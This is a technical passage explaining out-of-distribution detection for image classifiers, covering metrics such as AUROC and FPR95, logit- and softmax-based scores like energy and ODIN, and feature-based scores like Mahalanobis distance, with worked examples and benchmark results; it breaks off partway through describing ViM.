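# Out-of-distribution detection for down-weighting unreliable inputs in classifiers

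## Inputs outside the training distribution, and what a classifier can do with them

Out-of-distribution detection estimates whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from the same distribution as its training data. Most research on it concerns classifiers, models that assign each input to one class from a fixed list. A classifier returns a class for any input of the right format, even one that resembles nothing in its training data, and often reports high confidence. A detector gives the input a score that the surrounding system can use to discount such an answer, for instance by relying more on another source of information or by passing the case to a person.

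### Kinds of unfamiliar input

Waterbirds is the standard research dataset for training a classifier to sort photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), the dataset's makers cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto scenery from another, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. A classifier trained on these images might then receive a grainy photograph of a mallard at dusk, a sharp photograph of a mallard in a bamboo forest, and a photograph of an aeroplane above a lake.

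An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that produced the training photographs, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Write X for the input and Y for its class. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, define covariate shift as a change in P(X), the probabilities of the inputs, that leaves P(Y|X), the relation of input to class, as it was. Their example is a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, when the training photographs showed dogs on grass. Both mallards belong here, because a mallard is a waterbird in any light and in any forest. (Strictly, a shift is a difference between two distributions, and a single picture is only more or less probable under each of them. The mallard in the bamboo is improbable rather than impossible, since one training waterbird in twenty does stand on land.)

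The aeroplane is a case of semantic shift because its class is not on the classifier's list, so neither available answer is right. Formal definitions of semantic shift differ slightly. Tamang and colleagues require P(Y|X) to change, whether or not P(X) changes. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, require P(Y) to change and note that P(X) then changes too. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, hold P(X) fixed, which does not fit the aeroplane, because a training set of birds gives aeroplane pictures almost no probability. These differences matter little in their experiments, where the working test is whether the true class is on the list.

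A more consequential disagreement is whether covariate shift makes an input OOD. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark of detectors, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) count a blurry image of a dog as ID because a classifier should still recognise the dog. Ahmed and Courville (2019) argue in *Detecting semantic anomalies* that OOD detection is well motivated only when the shift is semantic. Yang and colleagues mostly agree with them, but make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical images, where a model should answer only for inputs exactly like its training data.

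The broader usage of OOD, which covers both kinds of shift, is more useful for down-weighting because a classifier can give an unreliable answer even when the input belongs to one of its classes. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) reports an experiment on a version of Waterbirds in which 90% of the training birds matched their background and the test set reversed that relation. An ordinary classifier scored 66% on the test set, while a model trained on birds that appeared equally often on both backgrounds scored 90%. The two kinds of shift still call for different treatment, because a better source of evidence might recover the correct answer for the mallard in the bamboo, but none of the classifier's classes is correct for the aeroplane.

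Researchers also grade OOD inputs by their distance from the training distribution, but they define that distance in different ways. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, calls a dataset near-OOD if only its classes are new and far-OOD if its visual style is obviously different as well. For the bird classifier, a bat in a tree would be near-OOD and a scanned handwritten digit far-OOD. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) instead measures distance by how often a group of classifiers confuses the OOD images with ID classes. For ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues found similarity of meaning too ambiguous to use and sorted the OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. Near-OOD datasets are therefore harder by construction on that benchmark.

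The problem is older than deep learning. Moya and Hush coined the name "one-class classification" in 1996 for learning from examples of a single class, typically a machine in normal operation, such as a helicopter gearbox, because examples of failure are scarce. Novelty detection, which Markou and Singh reviewed in 2003, means flagging inputs that fit none of the training categories, without having to tell those categories apart. Open-set recognition adds that requirement, so the system must classify the known classes correctly and also notice unknown ones. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) traces OOD detection to novelty detection and open-set recognition, and Yang and colleagues point to still earlier work on classifiers that may abstain. The present name came into use around 2017. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural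 Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) supplied a simple first method and the usual metrics. Open-set researchers tend to test by hiding some classes of one dataset, while OOD researchers bring in other datasets. This difference seems to be largely a matter of habit, since Wang and colleagues tried methods from each field on the other's benchmarks and found that methods that did well on one tended to do well on both.

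### Feature vector, logits and softmax

A neural classifier processes an image through many layers. The output of the last layer but one is the feature vector *h*, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that summarises the image. The final layer multiplies *h* by a matrix of learned weights and adds a constant for each class, which gives one score per class. These scores are the logits, *z*. The softmax function then turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

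pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 4 for waterbird and 1 for landbird give probabilities of 95% and 5%. Logits of −1 and −4 give the same probabilities, because only the difference between the logits matters. The probabilities therefore don't show the overall level of the logits, which might have distinguished a bird from an aeroplane. They must also sum to one over the listed classes, so an unfamiliar input can't be given any probability of being "neither".

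The exponential in the softmax grows so fast that a modest gap between logits can produce a probability near 1. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average probability of the predicted digit was 91%.

### The four parts of a down-weighting system

A system that reduces the influence of unreliable inputs has to settle four things. It needs a representation of the input, which may be the image itself, the feature vector or the logits. It needs a detection score, a number computed from that representation which ought to be higher for ID inputs than for OOD ones. A map then converts the score into a weight *w* between 0 and 1; a function that does this and multiplies some quantity by the result is a gate. Finally there is a fallback, the thing on which the system relies to the extent that the gate is closed. In the simplest arrangement

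output = *w* × prediction + (1 − *w*) × fallback

Suppose the bird classifier gives the aeroplane a 95% probability of being a waterbird, the gate is 0.2, and the fallback is an even prior of 50%. The output is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.59. A waterbird probability is still the wrong kind of answer for a picture of an aeroplane, but a system that acts only on confident answers would no longer act on this one.

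A detector that uses the classifier's own features is limited by what the classifier learned to rely on. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) finds that a Waterbirds classifier often assigns OOD images to the bird class that usually appears with their background. A detector built on the same features may therefore treat an OOD image as in-distribution because it has a familiar background, such as a lake.

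Refusal is the special case in which the weight is zero and the fallback is to give no answer. The usual detector compares its score with a threshold and labels the input ID or OOD, so the weight is either one or zero. In the driving example of Yang and colleagues, the fallback is the human driver, and the system hands over control when it detects a scene unlike any in its training.

The weight can apply to one part of the input instead of the whole prediction. A car with a camera and a radar could lower the camera's weight in fog and leave the radar's unchanged. The weight can also apply to a single feature. Yang and colleagues describe a method called ReAct, which truncates unusually high activations inside the network. Cutting an activation *a* down to a ceiling *c* is the same as multiplying it by *c*/*a*, so ReAct acts as a kind of gate, although its purpose is to sharpen a detection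 score. Some classifiers first predict human-understandable concepts, such as wing colour, and then predict the label from those concepts. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) introduces a model of this type, MixCEM, in which the weight applies to individual concepts.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose two detectors, A and B, score the same 20 ID photographs and 5 OOD pictures. Each row gives the score from each detector and the number of pictures that received those scores.

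| Score from A | Score from B | ID photographs | OOD pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.98 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.97 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.96 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.95 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.94 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.35 | 0.93 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.92 | 0 | 1 |

The most common metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of ID inputs that a detector accepts against the share of OOD inputs that it accepts, as the threshold is loosened. The area equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD one, so 50% is chance and 100% is a perfect ordering. The 20 ID photographs and 5 OOD pictures in the table form 100 pairs. The OOD picture that A scores 0.85 ranks below 10 ID photographs, the one at 0.65 below 16, the two at 0.45 below 19 each, and the one at 0.25 below all 20. A therefore orders 10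 + 16 + 19 + 19 + 20 = 84 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 84%.

FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, describes a single threshold. This is the highest threshold at which the detector accepts 95% of the ID inputs, here 19 of 20, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that it also accepts. For A the threshold is 0.55, and two of the five OOD pictures score above it, so FPR95 is 40%.

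Published FPR95 figures are not always comparable, because papers differ on which class is "positive". *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a paper on arc welding, uses the definition just given. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs. Under their definition, the detector in the table would have to catch all five OOD inputs and would wrongly flag 10 of the 20 ID photographs, giving an FPR95 of 50% instead of 40%.

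How well a detector works depends largely on how far the OOD inputs are from the training data. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) used a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The best detectors at the time reached an AUROC of about 99% when the OOD images were street-view house numbers, but only about 85% when they came from CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten other classes. Fort and colleagues raised the 85% to 96% by starting from a large pre-trained model, matching their rough estimate of human performance on the task.

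A detector with a seemingly good AUROC can still have a high FPR95. *RankOOD* (2025) lists the simplest detector, which scores inputs by their largest softmax probability, at an AUROC of 88% and an FPR95 of 48% on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10. Whether in-distribution or OOD inputs count as the positive class, a threshold that correctly identifies 95% of that class misclassifies nearly half of the other.

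### Why good ranking does not make a good gate

Detectors A and B order the 25 pictures identically, so their AUROC and FPR95 are identical too. If each score is used directly as the weight, the ID photographs keep on average 80% of their influence under A, and the OOD pictures keep 53%. Under B the averages are 97.5% and 94.8%, which makes B almost useless as a gate.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves their order leaves it unchanged, even one that squeezes them all into a narrow band near 1. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier, for example, the largest softmax probability separated digits from random noise with an AUROC of 90%, but it still averaged 91% on the noise. Weighting inputs by that probability would have left the noise with about nine-tenths of its influence. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that the softmax probability works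 for detection but is misleading as a direct measure of confidence.

*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) proposes the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), a metric for detectors whose scores feed into a later decision. It applies to scores between 0 and 1 that are higher for OOD inputs. AUTC is the average of the areas under two curves, which plot the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged and the share of OOD inputs missed against the threshold. A perfect detector gets 0 and an uninformative one gets 0.5. The area under the ID curve equals the mean score of the ID inputs, and the area under the OOD curve equals one minus the mean score of the OOD inputs. If a gate weights each input by one minus its score, AUTC is therefore the average of the influence that ID inputs lose and the influence that OOD inputs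 keep. Detector A, with its scores reversed, gets 0.37 and B gets 0.49.

ODIN and SNGP, two published detectors, were compared on CIFAR-10, with Tiny ImageNet, another set of small photographs, as the OOD data. ODIN had the better AUROC (99.1% against 97.4%) but the worse AUTC (0.34 against 0.26). If their scores were used as weights, ODIN would leave ID images with 55% of their influence and OOD images with 22%, while SNGP would leave ID images with 97% and OOD images with 50%. Both detectors rank the images almost perfectly, but neither one's scores would work well as weights without adjustment.

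A better map from score to weight can repair some of this, for example by stretching B's narrow band back out. But the right score at which the weight should fall depends on OOD inputs that nobody has yet collected. When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues set ODIN's threshold to accept 95% of the ID images, it let through 4% of Tiny ImageNet and 51% of the street-view house numbers. With its threshold set the same way, SNGP let through 14% of Tiny ImageNet and 5% of the house numbers.

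## Scores read from the classifier's outputs

Several widely used detection scores need only a trained classifier's outputs. They take little compute and don't change the classifier's predictions. They differ mainly in whether they use only the gaps between the logits or also the logits' overall level.

### Maximum softmax probability and entropy

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of the predicted class, and a low value suggests that the input is OOD. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested it on images, text and speech. It separated CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%, and handwritten digits from printed letters with 85%. It did much worse with a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text. When the OOD words came from weblogs, which are close to newspapers in style, the AUROC was 61% and the tagger's average confidence was 93%.

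MSP also predicts ordinary mistakes. On CIFAR-10, it separated correctly classified test images from misclassified ones with an AUROC of 93%. A low MSP can therefore mean that the input is unfamiliar or that it is a hard case of a familiar kind. This matters less for down-weighting than for detection, because both are reasons to trust the prediction less. (A more basic objection is that a classifier's confidence answers a different question from whether an input is familiar.)

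Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ, in bits, and for a yes-or-no prediction with probability *p* of "yes" this becomes

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

| Probability of "yes" | Entropy in bits | 1 − entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A gate equal to one minus the entropy would give almost no weight to a 60% prediction, but it would still give a weight of 0.71 to an aeroplane that the bird classifier classifies as a waterbird with 95% probability.

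With two classes, entropy falls steadily as the larger probability rises, so entropy and MSP rank inputs identically. With more classes, their rankings can differ. For example, the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum, but their entropies are 1 and 1.5 bits. This difference seems to matter little in practice. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the softmax probabilities from a uniform distribution, and its results closely tracked those of MSP. This divergence equals log K minus the entropy, where K is the number of classes.

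### Maximum logit and energy

The maximum logit is simply the largest class score before the softmax. The energy score combines all the logits:

E(*z*) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The logarithm here is natural. ID inputs should have lower energy than OOD inputs, so detectors use −E as the score, with higher values meaning more familiar inputs. The table compares these scores for three possible outputs of a three-class classifier.

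| Logits | MSP | Entropy in bits | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 1, 0) | 0.99 | 0.08 | 6 | −6.0 |
| (2, −3, −4) | 0.99 | 0.08 | 2 | −2.0 |
| (6, 6, 0) | 0.50 | 1.01 | 6 | −6.7 |

Subtracting 4 from each of the logits (6, 1, 0) gives (2, −3, −4). This lowers the maximum logit by 4 and raises the energy by 4 but leaves MSP and entropy unchanged.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, express the relation between the scores in one line:

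log MSP = maximum logit + E

For the logits (6, 1, 0), the log of the MSP is 6 − 6.009 = −0.009, which corresponds to an MSP of 0.991. ID inputs tend to have a high maximum logit and a low energy, so adding the two to get the log of the MSP cancels much of the information that could identify them. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a CIFAR-10 image and a street-view house number MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

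The energy therefore recovers the overall level of the logits, which one can loosely read as the total evidence for any of the known classes. Liu and colleagues make the stronger claim that the energy is "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs". They argue that training raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others by the same total amount, which reduces the energy of training images. But this doesn't guarantee anything about unfamiliar images. The training loss also doesn't fix the level of the logits, because it depends only on the softmax probabilities, which stay the same if one adds a constant to all the logits of an image. Familiar images tend to have lower energy, but this is an empirical regularity that can fail.

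On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues compared the two scores across six OOD datasets. Energy reduced the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%, but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On textures and house numbers, energy had a better FPR95 but a worse AUROC. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the average FPR95 only from 80% to 74%. Liu and colleagues obtained much larger gains by fine-tuning the classifier to widen the energy gap.

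The last row of the table, (6, 6, 0), shows a different weakness of MSP. The classifier gives two classes equally high logits, as might happen with two similar breeds of dog. MSP drops to 0.50, although the input may be familiar. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, argue that this becomes common when a classifier has hundreds of overlapping classes, and they propose using the maximum logit instead. The energy behaves similarly, because −E exceeds the maximum logit by at most the logarithm of the number of classes (2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand).

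On CIFAR-10, which has ten distinct classes, the two scores performed almost equally, with average AUROCs of 90.1% for MSP and 90.2% for the maximum logit. On Places365, which has photographs of 365 kinds of scene, the maximum logit raised the average from 76% to 86%. Much of that gain came from artificial inputs. AUROC rose from 72% to 98% on computer-generated blobs, but only from 61% to 64% on photographs of other kinds of scene.

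The maximum logit also suits classifiers that can assign several labels to one image. Their class probabilities don't have to sum to one, so MSP has no natural meaning for them. When Hendrycks and colleagues applied a softmax to such a classifier, AUROC fell by 19.6% on MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes.

A high maximum logit is useful evidence that an input is familiar, but the prediction may still be unreliable. A gate based on energy would give an input with logits (6, 6, 0) more weight than one with logits (6, 1, 0), although the predicted class for the first would be right only about half the time if the probabilities are accurate. A system that needs to discount ambiguous predictions as well as unfamiliar inputs would need something besides the energy.

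### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced ODIN, which modifies MSP in two ways. It divides the logits by a number called the temperature, T, and it slightly alters the image before scoring it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the image through the classifier and compute the softmax probability of the predicted class from the logits divided by T, for example 1,000.
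2. Compute the gradient of the logarithm of that probability with respect to the pixels. The sign of the gradient at each pixel shows whether a higher or lower value would raise the probability.
3. Shift every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises it.
4. Run the altered image through the classifier and take its MSP, again at temperature T, as the detection score.

The system still takes its class prediction from the original image.

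Suppose a photograph of a dog has logits of 8 for dog, 6 for cat and 0 for truck, while an OOD image has logits of 5, 2 and 2. At the usual temperature of 1, the dog photograph has an MSP of 0.88 and the OOD image 0.91, so MSP wrongly ranks the OOD image as the more likely to be in-distribution. The exponential gives most weight to the largest competing logit, which is high for the dog photograph because dogs look like cats. At T = 1,000 the exponentials are almost linear and all the competing logits count about equally. The score then depends on the average gap between the top logit and the rest, which is 5 for the dog photograph and 3 for the OOD image. Liang and colleagues found this pattern in real images. A dog image's logit for dog was close to its logit for cat and far above its logit for truck, while an image from Tiny ImageNet had one large logit and the rest nearly equal.

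The scores in this example, 0.3344 and 0.3340, are so close that a gate would have to rescale them before using them. Temperature scaling also doesn't recover the overall level of the logits, so (6, 1, 0) and (2, −3, −4) still receive equal scores.

For a small ε, the change to the pixels raises the logarithm of the score by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient. Liang and colleagues observed that this sum tends to be larger for ID images than for OOD images with the same starting score, so the change usually raises the ID image's score more. If ε is too large, the approximation no longer holds and detection gets worse.

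ODIN's original results were impressive on some networks. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, it cut FPR95 on crops from Tiny ImageNet from 34.7% to 4.3%. With a Wide ResNet, it cut FPR95 from 38.9% to 23.4%. When Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and treated the other 20 as OOD, ODIN reduced FPR95 only from 84% to 81%.

These results also depended on access to the OOD data, because Liang and colleagues chose T and ε for each OOD dataset using 1,000 of its images. They report that the choice of tuning images appears unimportant, but Hendrycks and colleagues considered this kind of tuning too lenient and left methods that relied on it out of their comparison. Generalized ODIN, a successor that changes how the classifier is trained, does not need OOD images.

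### Overconfidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a large family of neural networks becomes more confident as inputs move away from the training data. These networks use the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

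The proof relies on the fact that a ReLU network is linear in pieces. As long as the same units inside the network stay above zero, each logit is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The network has finitely many units, so the space of possible inputs divides into finitely many such regions, each of them convex. Now take an input *x* and multiply it by an ever larger number α, which moves it away from the origin in a straight line. A straight line that leaves a convex region can't enter it again, so the line must eventually stay in one region for good. From there on, the logit of each class *k* has the form

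zₖ = α sₖ + aₖ

where the slope sₖ and the constant aₖ no longer change. The class with the largest slope eventually wins, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α. If there are two classes with slopes 0.5 apart and equal constants, the gap is 5 at α = 10 and 10 at α = 20, which gives probabilities of 99.3% and 99.995%. The probability approaches 1 in almost every direction, the exceptions being directions in which the largest slopes are exactly equal.

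Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature slows this growth but doesn't stop it. Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique based on the classifier's outputs can identify these inputs as OOD. That seems too strong for the maximum logit and the energy. If the largest slope is negative, the maximum logit keeps falling and both scores correctly identify the input as OOD, even as MSP approaches 1. But if the largest slope is positive, the maximum logit grows without limit with the input's magnitude, and both scores wrongly indicate that the input is more familiar than any training image.

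Hein and colleagues checked the theorem by scaling up random noise images until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for handwritten digits and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real images, because their pixel values have a fixed range and so can't be scaled up indefinitely. But when they clipped the scaled noise to that range, each of the four classifiers they tested still gave at least 98.7% of the images a confidence above 95%. Confidence was lower on ordinary OOD photographs. The CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence was 95% on its own test images, 80% on house numbers and 76% on CIFAR-100.

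### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these scores as baselines. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared them on two CIFAR-100 classifiers of similar accuracy, one pre-trained on a large general dataset and the other trained only on CIFAR-100. The figures are averages over six OOD datasets.

| Score | FPR95, pre-trained | AUROC, pre-trained | FPR95, CIFAR-100 only | AUROC, CIFAR-100 only |
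|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 69.0% | 82.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |
| Maximum logit | 64.0% | 84.2% | 68.2% | 83.7% |
| ODIN | 64.0% | 84.2% | 68.2% | 83.7% |
| Energy | 58.4% | 85.5% | 66.0% | 84.3% |

Energy had the highest AUROC of the output-based scores on both classifiers, but it beat MSP by only two or three points. On the pre-trained classifier, the best detector in the comparison used internal features and reached an AUROC of 95.4%. Without pre-training, energy slightly outperformed two established detectors based on internal features, which scored 83.7% and 83.9%. Seleznova and colleagues suggest that general-purpose features suppress the irregular behaviour that scores such as ODIN and energy rely on.

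ODIN and the maximum logit have almost identical results, and *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) offers a possible reason. It reports that ID and OOD inputs often have similar mean logits, but OOD inputs have a lower maximum logit and higher logits for the other classes. If the mean were the same for every input, ranking by the maximum logit would give the same order as ranking by the average gap between the top logit and the rest, which ODIN measures at high temperature. The paper proposes this average gap as a score called LogitGap.

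Simple scores computed from the logits were the most consistent category across architectures in the benchmarks of *CORE* (2026), while detectors based on internal features varied most between convolutional networks and transformers. According to *BootOOD* (2025), large evaluations show that detectors added to an already trained classifier often stop improving on near-OOD inputs, which resemble the known classes. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that both output-based and feature-based detectors do worse when the classifier was trained on a single kind of image, such as medical scans or industrial inspection photographs. This problem does not show up in standard benchmarks because their training images are so varied.

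## Scores read from internal features and density models

A classifier with ten classes may reduce the 512 features in *h* to ten logits, and output-based scores cannot use differences between inputs that are lost in that step. Feature-based scores use *h* itself, and most measure how far it lies from the feature vectors of the training images.

### Mahalanobis distance

The simplest measure is the Euclidean distance from *h* to the mean feature vector of the nearest class. It takes no account of the fact that some features vary more than others, or that some rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for both. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute a mean μₖ for each class *k* and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how feature vectors scatter around their own class mean.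 The score is

M(*h*) = −minₖ (*h* − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μₖ)

All classes share Σ because there is rarely enough data to estimate a separate matrix for each class. CIFAR-100, for example, has 500 training images per class, and a covariance matrix for 512 features estimated from 500 images has no inverse.

Suppose the bird classifier has only two features, and for waterbirds both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.8. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a point (*a*, *b*) from the waterbird mean is then (*a*² − 1.6*ab* + *b*²) / 0.36.

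| Photograph | Features | Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1.5, 1.5) | 2.12 | 2.5 |
| Q | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 10 |

Q is closer to the mean by Euclidean distance but much further away by Mahalanobis distance. Neither of its features is unusual on its own, but Q is above average on only one of them, and waterbirds that are above average on one are usually above average on the other.

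If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance Σ, the log density of each class is a constant minus half the squared distance. The class probabilities are then a softmax over linear functions of *h*, as in a classifier's last layer, because the quadratic term *h*ᵀΣ⁻¹*h* is the same for every class and cancels. The squared distance retains this term, which grows as *h* moves away from all the classes at once.

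Lee and colleagues checked the Gaussian assumption by assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean, and accuracy was about the same as with the softmax. This is decent evidence that the means and the covariance describe the known classes well, but it doesn't prove that the features are Gaussian. We also learn little from it about the empty regions between and beyond the classes, where OOD inputs may fall.

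The method's early success owed a lot to two additions. One shifts the pixels slightly to raise the score, as ODIN does. The other computes the distance at several layers and combines the results, with weights from a logistic regression fitted to validation samples. These are the results for a CIFAR-10 classifier with street-view house numbers as the OOD data:

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
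| MSP | 89.9% | 67.5% |
| ODIN | 96.7% | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis, last feature layer only | 93.9% | 45.5% |
| Mahalanobis with shifted pixels | 98.3% | 7.7% |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 98.4% | 8.6% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 99.1% | 3.6% |

The plain distance beat MSP but lost clearly to ODIN.

### Why a better density model can be a worse detector

Generative models such as normalising flows learn a far more flexible density *p*(*x*) than a Gaussian, and they learn it over the images themselves. Their likelihood can serve as a detection score, but it is not always reliable. Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihood to street-view house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, so a detector that relied on likelihood would rank the house numbers as more familiar.

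One explanation is that, in many dimensions, the images with the highest density can be very different from typical ones. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. If a model treats each value as an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the log density is a constant minus half the sum of squares, and that sum is close to 3,072 for nearly every image the model would generate. Images with the same mean but half the standard deviation have a sum of squares near 768, so their log density is higher by (3,072 − 768) / 2 = 1,152. A uniform grey image has the highest density, although the model would practically never generate one. House numbers are smoother than photographs of animals and vehicles, and their pixel values vary less around a similar average. A detector could flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones, but it would still miss OOD images whose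 likelihood is in the usual range.

Another explanation concerns the background. Sky, walls and smooth surfaces fill much of a picture, and a model that predicts them well gives the picture a high likelihood whatever the object in it. Jie Ren and colleagues proposed a repair in 2019, which is to train another generative model that captures only the background and to use the log likelihood ratio

log *p*(*x*) − log *p*₀(*x*)

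where *p*₀ is the background model. Whatever both models predict equally well cancels. The repair depends on keeping *p*₀ ignorant of the foreground, because otherwise the useful part cancels too.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The same subtraction works on features. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, fit one more Gaussian to all the training features regardless of class. If MDₖ is the squared distance to class *k* and MD₀ the squared distance to this background Gaussian, the relative distance is

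RMDₖ(*h*) = MDₖ(*h*) − MD₀(*h*)

and the score is again minus the smallest value over the classes.

Suppose 100 features vary in the same way for every class and for OOD inputs. Together they add about 100 to any input's squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 14. If another feature separates an OOD input from the class means and adds 9, that increase is hard to detect against the variation from the other 100. Subtracting MD₀ removes the shared features' contributions, because MD₀ includes the same ones. It removes less of the informative feature's contribution, because the background Gaussian covers all the classes and is therefore wider along that feature.

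Ren and colleagues found this pattern in a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10 images. The OOD images stood out only in the 120 directions in which the features varied most, and the remaining directions obscured the difference. Using the relative distance raised the AUROC from 75% to 81%, although MSP already reached 80%. On a genomic benchmark, it raised the AUROC from 53% to 69%. The plain distance's AUROC on that benchmark had fallen from 66% to 53% as the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%.

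The advantage mostly disappeared in image models pre-trained on large datasets and then fine-tuned. With a fine-tuned vision transformer, the plain distance reached 94.4% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and the relative distance reached 93.1%. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning leaves few features that don't help separate the classes, so the relative distance has less to subtract.

The subtraction probably has a drawback that these near-OOD tests would not reveal. If an input is very unusual, but only in a feature that all the classes share, both distances rise together and their difference does not reflect how unusual the input is. A down-weighting system has to handle inputs of every kind, so it might be safer to compute both the unsubtracted distance and the difference.

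### Nearest neighbours and the length of the feature vector

A class mean is a poor reference point when a class has several clusters. Suppose the waterbird features form one group for swimming birds and another for flying birds. An OOD input that falls in the gap between them could lie exactly on the class mean and have a Mahalanobis distance of zero. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) avoids any assumption about shape. It divides every feature vector by its length, computes the Euclidean distance from the new vector to each training vector, and uses the *k*-th smallest:

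S(*h*) = −‖*ĥ* − *ĥ*₍ₖ₎‖, where *ĥ* = *h*/‖*h*‖

Here *ĥ*₍ₖ₎ is the *k*-th nearest training vector. Using the *k*-th neighbour instead of the nearest prevents a single odd training image from making nearby inputs look in-distribution. However, the system must store and search the training features.

In the CIFAR-100 comparison by Seleznova and colleagues, nearest neighbours reached an average AUROC of 92.2% and the Mahalanobis distance 90.7% with the pre-trained classifier. With a classifier trained only on ImageNet, they reached 61.3% and 43.6%, the second of which is below chance. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 92% on close-up textures but only 23% on photographs of plants from iNaturalist, so it usually ranked the plants as more familiar than the ImageNet test images.

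Part of the trouble seems to be the length of the feature vectors. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that length varies so much in some models that the Gaussian assumption fails badly. Dividing each vector by its length before fitting the Gaussians consistently improved the Mahalanobis scores across 44 models.

A feature vector's length carries some information about familiarity, but whether familiar inputs have longer or shorter vectors depends on the architecture. *CADRef* (Ling, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used the sum of a vector's absolute values alone as a score. On ImageNet, its AUROC was 80% with a ResNet, a convolutional network, and 20% with a vision transformer, so OOD inputs tended to have smaller vectors in the ResNet and larger ones in the transformer. Normalising therefore discards a useful signal in the ResNet and a misleading one in the transformer.

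### Combining features with logits

*ViM* (2022), short for virtual-logit matching, adds to the logits some of what they leave out. The calculation has four steps:

1. Move the origin of the feature space so that the constants in the last layer vanish, and find the directions in which the training features vary most. These span the main subspace. *In or Out?* (2023) uses 1,000 directions for vectors of 2,048 or more features.
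2. Split the new feature vector into a part inside that subspace and a remainder *r* outside it.
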